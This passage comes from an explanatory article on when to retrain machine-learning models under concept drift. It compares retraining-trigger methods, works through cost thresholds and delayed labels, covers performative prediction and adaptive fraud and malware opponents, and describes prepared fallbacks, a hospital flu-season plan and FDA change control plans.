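PILOT had the best average rank with every backbone, but the differences in error were often small. Compared with periodic retraining, its squared error averaged over the eight datasets was 0.2% lower with DLinear, 1.4% lower with iTransformer and 0.3% higher with TimesNet.

Trigger precision is the share of retrainings that took place while an unchanged model's error was rising, even slightly. The timing of periodic retraining doesn't depend on the error, so its precision of 48.2% is roughly what random timing would achieve. PILOT did better, at 70.7%, but about three in ten of its triggers were still false alarms.

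The episode hit rate is the share of continuous periods of rising error in which a policy retrained at least once. PILOT's was 46.8%, so it missed more than half of these episodes. KSWIN caught more of them, but only 51.4% of its triggers were correct.

On the four hourly datasets, PILOT partly estimates current accuracy rather than future error. The error of a 96-hour forecast can be computed only after all 96 outcomes have occurred, and a forecast made an hour later shares 95 of them. Across the 48-hour window, about three quarters of the outcomes that determine the "future" error have already occurred.

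#### Does the timing matter?

Kwak and colleagues also compared PILOT with an evenly spaced schedule with the same number of retrainings. With DLinear, PILOT had a lower error on seven of the eight datasets. On four datasets, the evenly spaced schedule did worse than no retraining, which suggests that badly timed retraining can do harm.

This result is hard to reconcile with the main test, where periodic retraining was also evenly spaced but beat no retraining on all eight datasets. On ETTh1, a dataset of hourly readings from an electricity transformer, 16 periodic retrainings gave an error of 0.4514 in the main test. In the matched test, about 17 gave 0.5619, compared with 0.4572 for no retraining. Either the exact dates matter a lot or the two tests differed in some other way, so the matched test is weak evidence for PILOT's timing.

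Another experiment suggests that a rise in error is the wrong thing to predict. Kwak and colleagues replaced the scorer's prediction with the true future rise, which isn't available in practice. With TimesNet, this raised the forecasting error on seven of eight datasets, and by an average of 2.6% across all eight. They suggest that the scorer filters out noise. The largest rises in error may also not occur when retraining would help most.

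On exchange-rate data, PILOT retrained iTransformer about 21 times and increased the error by 20% compared with no retraining. Fitting a model to the latest exchange rates may add more noise than useful information.

Kwak and colleagues tried to directly predict the benefit of retraining. They simulated retraining at each past date and compared the later error with and without it. Training the scorer on these results slightly lowered the average error with TimesNet but slightly raised it with the other two backbones. This training didn't solve the problem with exchange rates, perhaps because PILOT still triggered retraining whenever a score was high relative to its own average.

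### Why the UPF and PILOT studies disagree

In Kwak and colleagues' tests, UPF ranked below periodic retraining with all three backbones and, with iTransformer, below never retraining. The researchers had to adapt UPF, so this doesn't refute the original results. Regol and colleagues designed and tested it for classification, where the error lies between 0 and 1 and the user supplies the cost of retraining. Kwak and colleagues used it to forecast squared error, which has no upper limit, and chose α from three values by testing them on earlier data.

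The studies also measure success differently. Regol and colleagues include the cost of retraining, while Kwak and colleagues rank policies by forecasting error and use the number of retrainings only to break some ties. With DLinear on ETTm2, another electricity transformer dataset, PILOT retrained about 22 times and UPF about 13 times, and PILOT's error was 0.7% lower. Whether that improvement justifies about nine more retrainings depends on the cost of each one.

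In the study that proposed UPF, Regol and colleagues also changed a competing method. They ran CARA on an estimate of the old model's total loss, without the subtraction meant to prevent pointless retraining. The two studies therefore don't establish which of the three methods is best.

### The probability needed to act

Suppose retraining costs 3 units. If degradation is coming, retraining averts a loss of 6, and otherwise it averts nothing. With a probability p of degradation, the expected gain is 6p − 3, so the bank should retrain only if p is above 0.5. In general, the action threshold is

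p > (cost of retraining) / (loss averted).

*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* gives a similar rule with an example. When retraining costs about $1,000 and an outdated model loses $500 a day, retraining is worthwhile if the model would otherwise stay outdated for more than two days. The article recommends doubling and halving each cost to see whether the decision changes.

If each retraining costs 3 and every correct trigger averts a loss of 6, PILOT's precision of 0.707 gives an average gain of 6 × 0.707 − 3 = 1.24 per retraining. Periodic retraining, with a precision of 0.482, loses an average of 0.11. The precision needed to break even is 0.5 at this cost, but it falls to 0.33 if retraining costs 2, making both policies worthwhile, and rises to 0.75 if retraining costs 4.5, making neither worthwhile.

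This calculation favors both policies because precision measures only whether the error rose, and retraining may not help every time it does. Retraining must help in more than 71% of the cases that PILOT correctly identifies for PILOT to break even at a cost of 3.

Precision is also an average over many warnings, while the threshold applies to each decision. Suppose half of a method's warnings have a 95% chance of being right and the other half have a 46% chance. The overall precision is about 71%, but the bank should ignore the weaker warnings because acting on one loses 0.24 on average.

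The best retraining policy depends on the cost of retraining. In tests on 13 data streams, Sadeghian and colleagues found that frequent retraining worked best when its cost was low. At higher costs, their more selective policy did better on four of the streams than periodic retraining, retraining after every alarm or not retraining at all, but only within a limited range of costs on each stream.

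An organisation sometimes has to choose between lower cost and better predictions. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compares yearly retraining with a policy that acts only when it detects drift. Over nine years, yearly retraining cost 45 units and had an average AUC of 0.661, while the selective policy cost 12 units and had an average AUC of 0.641. The paper attributes the 12 units to one retraining and two recalibrations, but at its stated costs of 5 units per retraining and 1 per recalibration, the total would be only 7. The selective policy costs less at either figure, but these results don't show whether the saving is worth the lower AUC.

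### False alarms and missed episodes

The total gain also depends on how many episodes a policy catches. Let π be its precision, h its hit rate and c the cost of retraining. If it retrains once in each episode it catches, it needs 1/π retrainings per caught episode on average, including false alarms. If each caught episode averts a loss of 6, the average gain per episode is

h × (6 − c/π).

| Policy | Gain per episode, c = 1 | Gain per episode, c = 3 |
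|---|---|---|
| PILOT | 2.15 | 0.82 |
| KSWIN | 2.33 | 0.09 |
| Periodic | 1.64 | −0.09 |
| UPF | 1.31 | −0.31 |
| CARA | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Perfect warnings | 5.00 | 3.00 |

KSWIN does best when retraining costs little, because it catches more episodes. PILOT does better once retraining costs more than about 1.4, because false alarms then cost more. This comparison is only an illustration, since real policies may retrain several times in one episode and some episodes matter more than others.

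With a limited budget, false alarms can also cause missed episodes. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, ran 3,933 simulations in which each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. One policy retrained when the recent error exceeded a threshold, another when ADWIN raised an alarm, and a third at regular intervals. On artificial data, with models that stayed frozen between retrainings, the average accuracy after drift began was:

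| Policy | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Periodic retraining clearly did best for sudden and gradual drift. The error threshold did better for recurring drift, but that difference was not statistically significant.

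The error-threshold policy often retrained in response to random fluctuations. When new models were quick to train and deploy, it used all its allowed retrainings, an average of 11.7, before the drift. Slower deployment raised its accuracy after sudden drift from 49.3% to 71.7%. The policy couldn't start another retraining while one was in progress, so it had less opportunity to respond to false alarms.

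Under gradual drift, ADWIN used only about 30% of its budget because the error rose too slowly to trigger many alarms.

Slow deployment can also disrupt a regular schedule. If retraining and deployment take 520 steps but the schedule calls for a new model every 500, the system has to skip every other retraining, even though there is money left for the skipped ones.

Dasari always started the drift halfway through the data, which suits a regular schedule because half its retraining budget is still left at that point. The simulations also test policies that react to drift rather than forecast it. But a forecasting method with the same budget would also have to choose between acting on a doubtful warning and saving a retraining for later.

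False alarms may be especially common in fraud detection. Dasari examined a public dataset of about 590,000 transactions, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. By the second half of the data, 190 of the 428 inputs had changed, but accuracy did not consistently fall. The error rate was volatile because fraud was rare, and ADWIN used its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 settings.

### Late labels and unreliable probabilities

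Late labels can raise the action threshold. Suppose the loss of 6 units builds up at 1 unit a week. If the bank has to wait two weeks for labels that show the new conditions, retraining can prevent only 4 units of the loss. Since retraining costs 3 units, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and acting on a warning with PILOT's precision would lose 0.17 units on average. With a three-week delay, retraining couldn't make a profit even if degradation were certain.

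The length of the episode matters for the same reason. If thieves drop the new tactic after four weeks, a two-week delay leaves the new model only two weeks to help. *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift* (2025) similarly finds that the best training and deployment policy depends on how long each set of conditions lasts.

Late labels also make the forecast less reliable. Signals that need labels, including error rates and the Prediction Uncertainty Index, are available only up to the newest labelled case. If the delay removed half of PILOT's advantage over periodic retraining, PILOT's precision would fall to 59%. Retraining on a warning would still be worthwhile on average if a correct warning averted a loss of 6, but it would lose 0.62 on average if a correct warning averted a loss of only 4.

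Few experiments show how large these effects are in practice. Dasari assumes that labels arrive immediately and finds that, when a simple model is updated after every example, the choice of retraining policy makes no practically significant difference in any of 54 comparisons. A bank whose labels arrive a month late can't rely on this result.

Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, tested a learned retraining policy on flight data with delayed labels. The model's F1 score rose from 0.206 to 0.223 when the labels arrived ten batches late. But the model was hardly better than guessing, with a balanced accuracy of about 51% in the main test, so this rise doesn't show that delay is harmless. About 17.5% of flights were late, so predicting that every flight would be late would give a higher F1 score, about 0.30.

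The threshold also requires calibrated probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of degradation in cases where the true frequency is 40%. If retraining costs 3 and averts a loss of 6 when the model would have degraded, the bank expects to gain 0.6 from each retraining but loses 0.6 on average. If the forecaster instead gives 40% when the true frequency is 60%, the bank keeps the old model and misses an average gain of 0.6.

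The bank can correct this by checking how often past forecasts came true. If degradation followed only 40% of its "60%" forecasts, it should treat a new "60%" forecast as 40%. With PILOT, the bank would need this step in any case, because PILOT's score is not a probability. It would have to record how often retraining helped at each score level.

Mistakes about cost may matter less than mistakes about probability. When Regol and colleagues gave UPF the wrong α on the game review data, the total cost rose by more than 1% only when α was far off. Overestimating the cost of retraining did more harm than underestimating it.

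The bank needs many warnings to check the probabilities. If 14 of 20 warnings were correct, the observed precision would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 85%, so the bank couldn't be confident that the true precision was above 50%. At one warning a month, even 20 warnings would take 20 months to collect, and the pattern of drift could change in the meantime.

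## When the response changes the drift

A model can change the data it receives later, but the forecasts so far assume that drift happens whatever the bank does. For example, thieves abandon a tactic once the bank's model blocks it. A lender that expects an applicant to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative.

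Some performative predictions bring about the outcome they predict, as in the lending example, and others prevent it. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) describes an employment service that may offer training to people who its model predicts will stay unemployed for a long time. If the training works, they find jobs sooner than predicted.

### Retraining on data the model has changed

Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Perdomo and colleagues define the model's performative risk as its expected loss on that data:

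PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

Suppose a model makes a single prediction, θ, and outcomes then average 10 + 0.5θ. Each retraining sets θ to the latest average. If θ starts at 0, the next three predictions are 10, 15 and 17.5, and later ones approach 20, where the prediction equals the average outcome. A drift detector could raise an alarm after each early retraining, although nothing outside the system has changed.

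The table shows what happens when the coefficient of θ is different.

| Coefficient | Predictions after each retraining, starting from 0 | Stable prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | 20 |
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | None |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | −50, but retraining moves away from it |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | 6.67 |
| −1.2 | 10, −2, 12.4, −4.9 | 4.55, but retraining moves away from it |

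Above 1, each retraining causes a larger change than the one before. In practice, something eventually limits the growth, such as the number of hours people can spend watching videos.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε is the sensitivity, the most the data distribution can move when the parameters move by one unit. The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the loss rises around the best model, and the smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. If the loss is half the squared error, γ and β are both 1, so a coefficient of 0.5 meets the condition and 1.2 doesn't. The theorem also assumes unlimited data. With finite samples, retraining only gets close to the stable model.

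Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge even when the feedback is strong. With a coefficient of 1.2 and a penalty of 0.5, each new prediction is (10 + 1.2θ)/1.5, and the sequence approaches 33.3. Outcomes then average 50, so the predictions are a third too low. A video platform might accept this if it only needs to rank videos, because the penalty shrinks all predictions by the same proportion. But the ranking can change if some videos respond to promotion more than others.

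A stable model isn't always optimal. Suppose a person's chance of success is 70% plus one fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. The stable model predicts 75%, and 75% of people succeed. The optimal model predicts 83%, and only 77% succeed. Its mean squared error is still lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188 for the stable model, because the higher prediction makes outcomes less uncertain. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two models are close together when the feedback is weak.

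### Feedback and outside drift together

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data, which rules out outside drift. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)·D(θ) + αₜ·Pₜ,

where Pₜ is data that the model doesn't affect and αₜ is its share at time t. Retraining can then tolerate a sensitivity of up to γ / ((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest share over time. If a quarter of the data don't respond to the model, a coefficient of 1.2 has the effect of 0.9, and retraining no longer diverges.

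However, the stable model now moves, and feedback can amplify the movement. In the original example, if the baseline rises from 10 to 12, the stable prediction rises from 20 to 24, which is twice the baseline's increase. With a coefficient of 0.9, it would rise by ten times the baseline's increase.

Lee and Zrnic tested retraining on a simulation based on credit records, in which some applicants changed their details to get a better score and others ignored the model. They measured how much worse retraining did than the stable model for each round. When the group that ignored the model changed at random every round, retraining did better if that group's share shrank quickly, so this outside drift was a problem for retraining. A group that stayed the same helped retraining, which did better if the group's share remained large.

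### Estimating the response before deployment

If an organisation knew D(θ), it could work out what data a new model would produce and prepare for the drift before deployment. In the example, it could deploy a prediction of 20 immediately instead of approaching it through 10, 15 and 17.5.

Hardt shows that two retrainings are enough to estimate the feedback when nothing else changes. The predictions rose from 0 to 10 and then to 15, so the feedback coefficient is 5/10 = 0.5. The baseline is 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10, and the stable prediction is 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20.

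Hardt points out that outside drift invalidates this calculation. If the baseline rises to 12 before the second retraining, the predictions are 0, 10 and 17. The estimated coefficient is then 0.7 instead of 0.5, and the estimated stable prediction is 33.3 instead of 24. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) introduces a detector that separates drift caused by a model from other drift, but demonstrates it on three datasets with artificially added feedback.

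Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, propose a more general method. The organisation deploys a range of models, fits a formula for D(θ) to the results, and chooses the model with the lowest loss according to the formula. Lin and Zrnic prove that the extra loss, compared with the optimal model, is at most

2 × (error from using the wrong kind of formula + error from limited data).

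More data reduce only the second error. For a broad class of problems, that error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as many. For one method that assumes no formula, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of model parameters. With ten parameters, halving that guarantee takes about 2,000 times as many observations. An approximate formula can therefore be more useful than none. But the organisation still has to try varied models on real customers, and some of those models will perform badly.

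*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), explains that data on how distributions respond to models are very hard to collect, so researchers often take real data and simulate the response.

*Performative Time-Series Forecasting* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses only real data. Its method, FPS, first forecasts an input that responds to events, such as how much people travel during an epidemic, and then uses that forecast to predict the target, such as deaths from COVID-19. Compared with ordinary training, FPS reduced the average error by 37.1% for COVID-19 deaths and 12.8% for traffic. In a stricter test with weekly retraining from October 2021 to March 2022, it reduced the error for deaths by 16.3%.

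These results show that forecasting travel first is useful, but not that FPS can predict the effect of its own forecasts. The researchers ran the models on past data, so the forecasts didn't change anyone's travel plans. FPS also learns the delay between travel and deaths, which would exist even if nobody published a forecast.

### Opponents who adapt

When opponents respond to a model, acting on a forecast can make it wrong. Suppose thieves always use whichever kind of payment the bank isn't checking. When the bank checks foreign payments, all fraud is domestic. The next model therefore checks domestic payments, and the thieves switch to foreign ones. The history looks like the earlier example of two opposite rules that alternate, which a forecaster could predict correctly every time. But if the bank anticipates the switch and changes its checks first, the thieves avoid the new checks. Checking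 a random half of each kind of payment would catch half the fraud whatever the thieves do.

Randomisation also helps in theory. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), by Farina and Perdomo, proves that a mixture of models can be stable even when behaviour changes abruptly. Any online learning algorithm whose average regret falls to zero produces such a mixture. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a method that needs exponentially fewer deployments when the loss is convex. Stability here means only that no single fixed model would do better on the same data, so thieves may still succeed often.

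Real opponents usually adapt more slowly. Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (2012) found in *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* that the measured features of spam moved steadily closer to those of legitimate email over 30 months. They trained a spam filter to perform as well as possible against a simulated spammer, who shifts the features of past messages to cause as many errors as possible. A penalty discourages large shifts, because the message must still persuade its reader.

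Colbaugh and colleagues trained the filter once, on 2,000 emails, and tested it on the next four years. Its accuracy barely fell, while a standard filter's fell substantially. In a similar study, the standard filter's accuracy fell from 97% to 75%, while a filter that anticipated spammers stayed above 95%. But the standard filter was never retrained, so these studies don't show that anticipating spammers beats regular retraining.

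Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues made that comparison for malicious software in *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024). They used two datasets. Ember contains a million files labelled by month, and the other contains 3.7 million files that the security company Avast collected in the second half of 2019. They retrained a classifier every month on Ember and every week on the Avast data, and tested each version on the following period.

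They tried adding two kinds of artificial examples to the training data. They made the first kind by altering the features of known malware to fool the current classifier. For the second, they trained neural networks on how malware families had changed in the past, then applied similar changes to recent examples. Both methods produced numerical descriptions of files, not working malware. The table shows the average change in the share of malware detected, compared with ordinary retraining.

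| Added training data | Ember | Avast |
|---|---|---|
| Altered to fool the classifier | −0.6 points | +0.6 points |
| Forecast from past changes | +1.3 points | +3.2 points |
| Real future malware, as an upper limit | +5.9 points | +7.0 points |

The forecasts achieved 22% of the possible gain on Ember and 46% on the Avast data. The largest gain in any week was 13 points. But in the last week of the Avast test, the classifier trained on forecasts raised three times as many false alarms as the ordinary one.

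These figures cover only the 21 malware families that changed most in each dataset. Bošanský and colleagues chose them partly by comparing training data with later test data, which a company couldn't do in advance. When they tested all families in the Avast data, weekly retraining already came close to the upper limit.

The method that targeted the current classifier barely helped. The networks that produced the better forecasts learned from past changes in malware without using the classifier, so they forecast ordinary drift rather than the response to a particular model.

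*REPLICANT* (2026) finds a similar separation between resisting attacks and staying accurate over three years. Training malware detectors against simulated attackers stopped nearly all simulated attacks, but raised a score for accuracy over time only from 26.7 to 29.5. Updating the detectors with labels for selected new files raised the score to 49.8, but at least 88% of simulated attacks still succeeded. Combining the two methods let about 20% of attacks through, so a defender needs to keep updating against both attacks and changes over time.

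The spam study and both malware studies measured drift with old messages or files, whose authors had never faced the new classifiers. If a company deployed one of these classifiers, attackers could respond to it in ways that the old data don't show.

### Checking a forecast after acting on it

A forecast is harder to check once somebody acts on it. Suppose a bank retrains its model after each of 20 warnings, and accuracy falls after only two of them. Perhaps 12 falls were coming and retraining prevented ten, or perhaps only two were coming and retraining did nothing. The bank would see the same results in both cases, so it can't tell how reliable the warnings were.

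Training on these results can make the next model worse. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) describes risk scores with this problem as "victims of their own success". *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that takes preventive action when a model predicts that a patient is likely to be readmitted. Suppose some patients have a 40% risk without preventive action, the action halves it, and the hospital acts on any prediction above 30%. Only 20% of these patients are then readmitted, so a model retrained on their outcomes predicts 20%. The hospital stops acting, and the risk goes back to 40%.

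#### Running the old model silently

The bank can deploy the new model, keep calculating the old model's predictions without using them for decisions, and compare both sets of predictions with the outcomes. Kwak and colleagues similarly judge PILOT's triggers by the error of an unchanged model. Running both models takes some computing time and maintenance, but no customer has to receive worse decisions.

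Comparing the old and new models is fair if the choice of model doesn't affect the data. Otherwise, the comparison tests the old model on data that the new model has changed. It also can't be used to evaluate other responses to a warning, such as assigning more investigators, if they change the outcomes.

#### Randomising or staggering the response

The bank can keep the old model for a randomly chosen group of customers. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) likens such a group to the control group in a clinical trial. If this group and the other customers don't affect each other, the difference between them shows the effect of the new model.

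The drawback is that the control group doesn't benefit from the new model. Suppose the new model catches 80% of frauds and the old one 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the bank would need about 1,100 frauds in each group. If one payment in 100 is fraudulent, each group would need 110,000 payments, and in the control group the old model would miss about 55 frauds that the new one would have caught. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* acknowledges the ethical problem but argues that the alternatives make predictions less accurate for everyone.

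Randomly deciding whether to act on each warning would take longer. If accuracy fell after six of ten warnings that the bank ignored and one of ten that it acted on, the difference would still not quite be statistically significant (p = 0.057).

With a staggered rollout, every group eventually gets the new model, but the bank has less time to compare groups with and without it. If labels take 30 days and the rollout takes two weeks, every group will have the new model before the first labels arrive. The order should also be random, because the bank might otherwise start with the regions where it expects the most fraud.

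Opponents can undermine both designs. If thieves blocked by the new model move to the control group, fraud rises there and the new model looks better than it is.

#### Replaying logged data

Replaying old data through the new model takes the fewest resources and puts no customers at risk. But the logs contain only outcomes that occurred under the old model. Suppose that in the original example the old model predicts 10 and the new one predicts 15. The table compares the gap between the prediction and the average outcome under each method.

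| Method | Old model's error | New model's error | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random groups | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Old model run silently | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Replay of old data | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Comparing random groups gives the correct answer, as long as each group responds only to its own model. Replay makes the new model look perfect because outcomes averaged 15 under the old model, but they average 17.5 once the new model is in use. Running the old model silently makes the improvement look twice as large as it is, because the new model has pushed outcomes further from the old prediction. With a coefficient of −0.5, the silent comparison would show no improvement, although the true improvement would still be 2.5.

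Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, calculate how much error replay can miss. For squared error and a linear response, the missed error is the square of the response coefficient times the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. Here that is 0.25 × 25 = 6.25, the square of the 2.5 that replay missed.

More data of the same kind won't solve this problem. If a lender's model always gives the same prediction for the same applicant details, the lender can't use its logs to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of those details. Applicants with poor credit histories might default because of their finances, their higher interest rates or both.

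Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that logs can become informative if the lender records each prediction and the predictions vary partly at random. Predictions that fall into a few bands can also help, because applicants just above and below a cutoff are nearly alike but may pay different rates. Fraud logs are also incomplete, because a bank may never learn whether a payment it blocked was genuine. It could find out by letting through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise block, but this would allow some extra fraud.

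## Countermeasures prepared in advance

A warning may come only two weeks before a model degrades, which is often too little time to train, test and approve a replacement. Organisations can do much of this work before any warning. What they should prepare depends on how specific the forecast is.

| What the forecast gives | What to prepare | What happens if the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only a higher risk of drift | Closer monitoring, faster labelling, wider safety margins, robust training | The organisation pays for protection it didn't need |
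| A known condition will return | A tested stored model or a scheduled switch | The wrong model is in use until somebody switches back |
| The direction and size of a change | Reweighted data, an adjusted model or adjusted probabilities | The correction adds errors |
| The model will probably fail | A simpler fallback or withdrawal | The organisation gives up a model that still worked |

### When only the risk is known

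Checking a model's inputs daily instead of weekly reveals a sudden change about three days sooner on average. It also gives seven times as many chances of a false alarm, unless the organisation makes the alarm less sensitive.

Faster labelling means paying people to check some outcomes early. If a model is wrong 10% of the time, a random sample of 400 labelled cases measures its error rate to within about three percentage points. A sample of that size is of little use for measuring how much fraud a bank misses, because if one case in 100 is fraudulent, the sample contains only about four frauds.

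A safety margin protects against larger errors without changing the model. Suppose a hospital's bed forecasts have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of four beds. Seven spare beds keep the chance of running out at about 5%. If the hospital expects the standard deviation to rise to six during an uncertain period, it needs ten spare beds to keep the same protection.

The model itself can also be made less sensitive to change. Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for the worst case among a set of possible distributions, instead of for the average of past data. It chooses the parameters θ that solve

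min over θ of max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)],

where 𝒬 is the set of distributions that the organisation wants to guard against and ℓ is the loss on one case.

In this invented example, a ward admits an average of 10 patients on ordinary days and 20 on surge days. The model can't distinguish between them, so it makes the same prediction every day. In the past, 10% of days were surge days. The table shows the average squared difference between the prediction and the expected number of patients.

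| Training | Prediction | 10% surge days | 30% surge days | Only surge days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11 | 9 | 25 | 81 |
| Robust to between 0% and 30% surge days | 13 | 13 | 21 | 49 |
| Robust to any share | 15 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Protecting against any share of surge days almost triples the error in ordinary conditions. Protecting against a narrower range of shares adds less error, so even a vague forecast is useful if it rules out some of the possibilities. But the narrower protection raises the error by 4 in an ordinary month and lowers it by 4 in a month with 30% surge days, so it reduces the average error only if the surge months are more common than ordinary ones. Robust training makes more sense when the hospital can't estimate how likely surge months are, or when a few very large errors do more harm than many small ones.

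The set 𝒬 must also contain the change that actually happens. Training against simulated attacks, for example, did little to keep the malware detectors in *REPLICANT* accurate over time. Shrinking a model's parameters takes less computation, but it helped only slightly in Madaan and colleagues' tests.

### When the condition is known

If the bank expects an old condition to return, it can keep a model for that condition ready, because the most recent model isn't always the best match for the next data. *Matchmaker* (Mallick, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system for this, built for data centres. It reports that the accuracy of two models in use at a large cloud provider fell by up to 40% despite frequent retraining.

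The patent application *Data Drift Mitigation in Machine Learning for Large-Scale Systems* (European Patent Office, 2024) describes a system that sorts past training data into clusters, compares incoming data with them and uses the comparison to choose a model. The models are ready beforehand, but the system chooses one based on data that have already arrived, not on a forecast.

*A Scalable Approach to Covariate and Concept Drift Management* (2024) instead trains on relevant batches of past data. It reports higher accuracy and lower costs on real and artificial data. This method prepares less in advance, because the model still has to be trained. Wu and colleagues' tests of MICE provide the strongest evidence that stored conditions are worth keeping.

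A model can become unusable while in storage. Since last winter, a hospital may have replaced a laboratory code or started to admit patients from another district. The hospital should therefore run the stored model on current inputs before it is needed, as well as testing it on data from past winters.

*Model Drift in Machine Learning* (Geetha, 2021) describes a design in which the current model (the "champion") and a possible replacement (the "challenger") both process all the data. If the winter model already runs as a challenger, a scheduled switch only changes which predictions the staff see, and the hospital can reverse it just as quickly.

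### When the direction is known

An organisation that can forecast the direction and size of a change can reweight its training data, as DDG-DA does, or adjust the model directly. For language models, preventative steering is a similar measure against a predicted effect of fine-tuning.

If only the outcome rate will change, the organisation can correct the model's probabilities without retraining. Let π be the old rate and π′ the forecast rate. The corrected odds are

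new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

Suppose 5% of a hospital's emergency patients had flu when it trained a diagnostic model, and it expects 15% next month. This increase multiplies each patient's odds of having flu by about 3.35, so the hospital should correct a predicted risk of 20% to about 46%. The correction assumes that the model's inputs are distributed as before among patients with flu and among patients without it. If the share of patients with flu stays at 5%, the hospital will assign a 46% risk to patients whose true risk is still 20%.

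Recalibration uses observed outcomes to correct probabilities. A common version is

log-odds(new) = a + b × log-odds(old).

The hospital can prepare the procedure in advance and estimate a and b when labels arrive. Estimating these two numbers takes far fewer labels than training a new model. For Kopanitsa's patient deterioration system, whose calibration slope fell to 0.71, setting b = 0.71 and a = 0 changes a predicted risk of 90% to 83% and one of 10% to 17%.

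Recalibration doesn't change how a model ranks patients, so it couldn't restore that system's AUC, which had also fallen. It suits the Veterans Affairs models better because they still ranked patients well.

### Simpler fallbacks and withdrawal

When nobody knows how a model will fail, a simple rule may be safer than another complex model, as it was for exchange rates in Soriano and colleagues' tests. A hospital could fall back on the average number of beds used in the past week, plus a margin.

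Withdrawal means people do the work without the model, as when the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alert in 2020. A hospital should decide in advance when to withdraw a model. For example, suppose each alert takes 15 minutes to check, and the hospital is willing to spend five hours on checks for every case it finds. It should withdraw the model if fewer than one in 20 alerts is correct. Staff also need to practise working without the model, or the hospital may not be able to withdraw it safely.

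### A plan for the flu season

In this invented example, a hospital predicts how many beds emergency patients will need seven days later. It retrains its model every month, but in past flu surges the predictions have been about 12 beds too low. The hospital has records from eight winters, and it agrees on this plan in September:

| Part of the plan | Decision |
|---|---|
| Signal | The share of flu tests that are positive, which the regional laboratory publishes every Monday |
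| Threshold | Above 10% for two weeks in a row |
| Prepared action | Switch to a winter model that gives past surges more weight, and staff 12 reserve beds |
| Test before release | In at least four of the last five winters, the winter model must have a lower error in surge weeks than the monthly model, with both trained only on earlier data |
| Way back | Return to the monthly model when the signal is below 10% for two weeks in a row, when the monthly model has had a lower error on the last seven completed forecasts since the switch, or on 31 March |

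The threshold for acting depends on cost. Staffing the reserve beds costs $40,000 and averts a $100,000 loss if a surge comes, so the hospital should act when the probability of a surge is above 40%. The signal has crossed 10% ten times, and a surge followed eight times. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 49% to 94%, so acting is worthwhile even at the low end. But if the hospital chose the 10% signal level because it worked best in these same winters, future results will probably be worse.

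Surges have started about 14 days after the signal crossed the threshold. The hospital makes its forecast for the first day of the surge seven days ahead, so it has only a week to switch models. It couldn't reliably train and test the winter model in that time, so it does both in September.

The test is weak because a winter model that was no better than the monthly one would still pass about 19% of the time. From October, the hospital also runs the winter model silently. The silent run shows whether the model's inputs arrive correctly and its predictions are plausible, but not whether it will be accurate in a surge.

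A mistaken switch would last about two weeks, because the first seven forecasts after the switch are complete only on day 14 and the signal requires two low readings. Comparing the two models is fair as long as the forecasts don't change how many patients the hospital admits. If both models are more than 20 beds off for three days in a row, the hospital uses last week's average and asks a planner to adjust it by hand.

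The hospital should also test an ordinary model with the share of positive flu tests as an input. If that model does as well in past winters, the hospital doesn't need to switch models.

### Approving changes beforehand in the United States

The hospital could probably carry out this plan without approval from a US regulator, because US law doesn't treat software for hospital administration as a medical device. Software that helps to diagnose or treat patients often does need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and so do significant changes to it. Getting that authorisation could take longer than the drift.

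Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025, is the current guidance for devices that use AI. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
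- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change.
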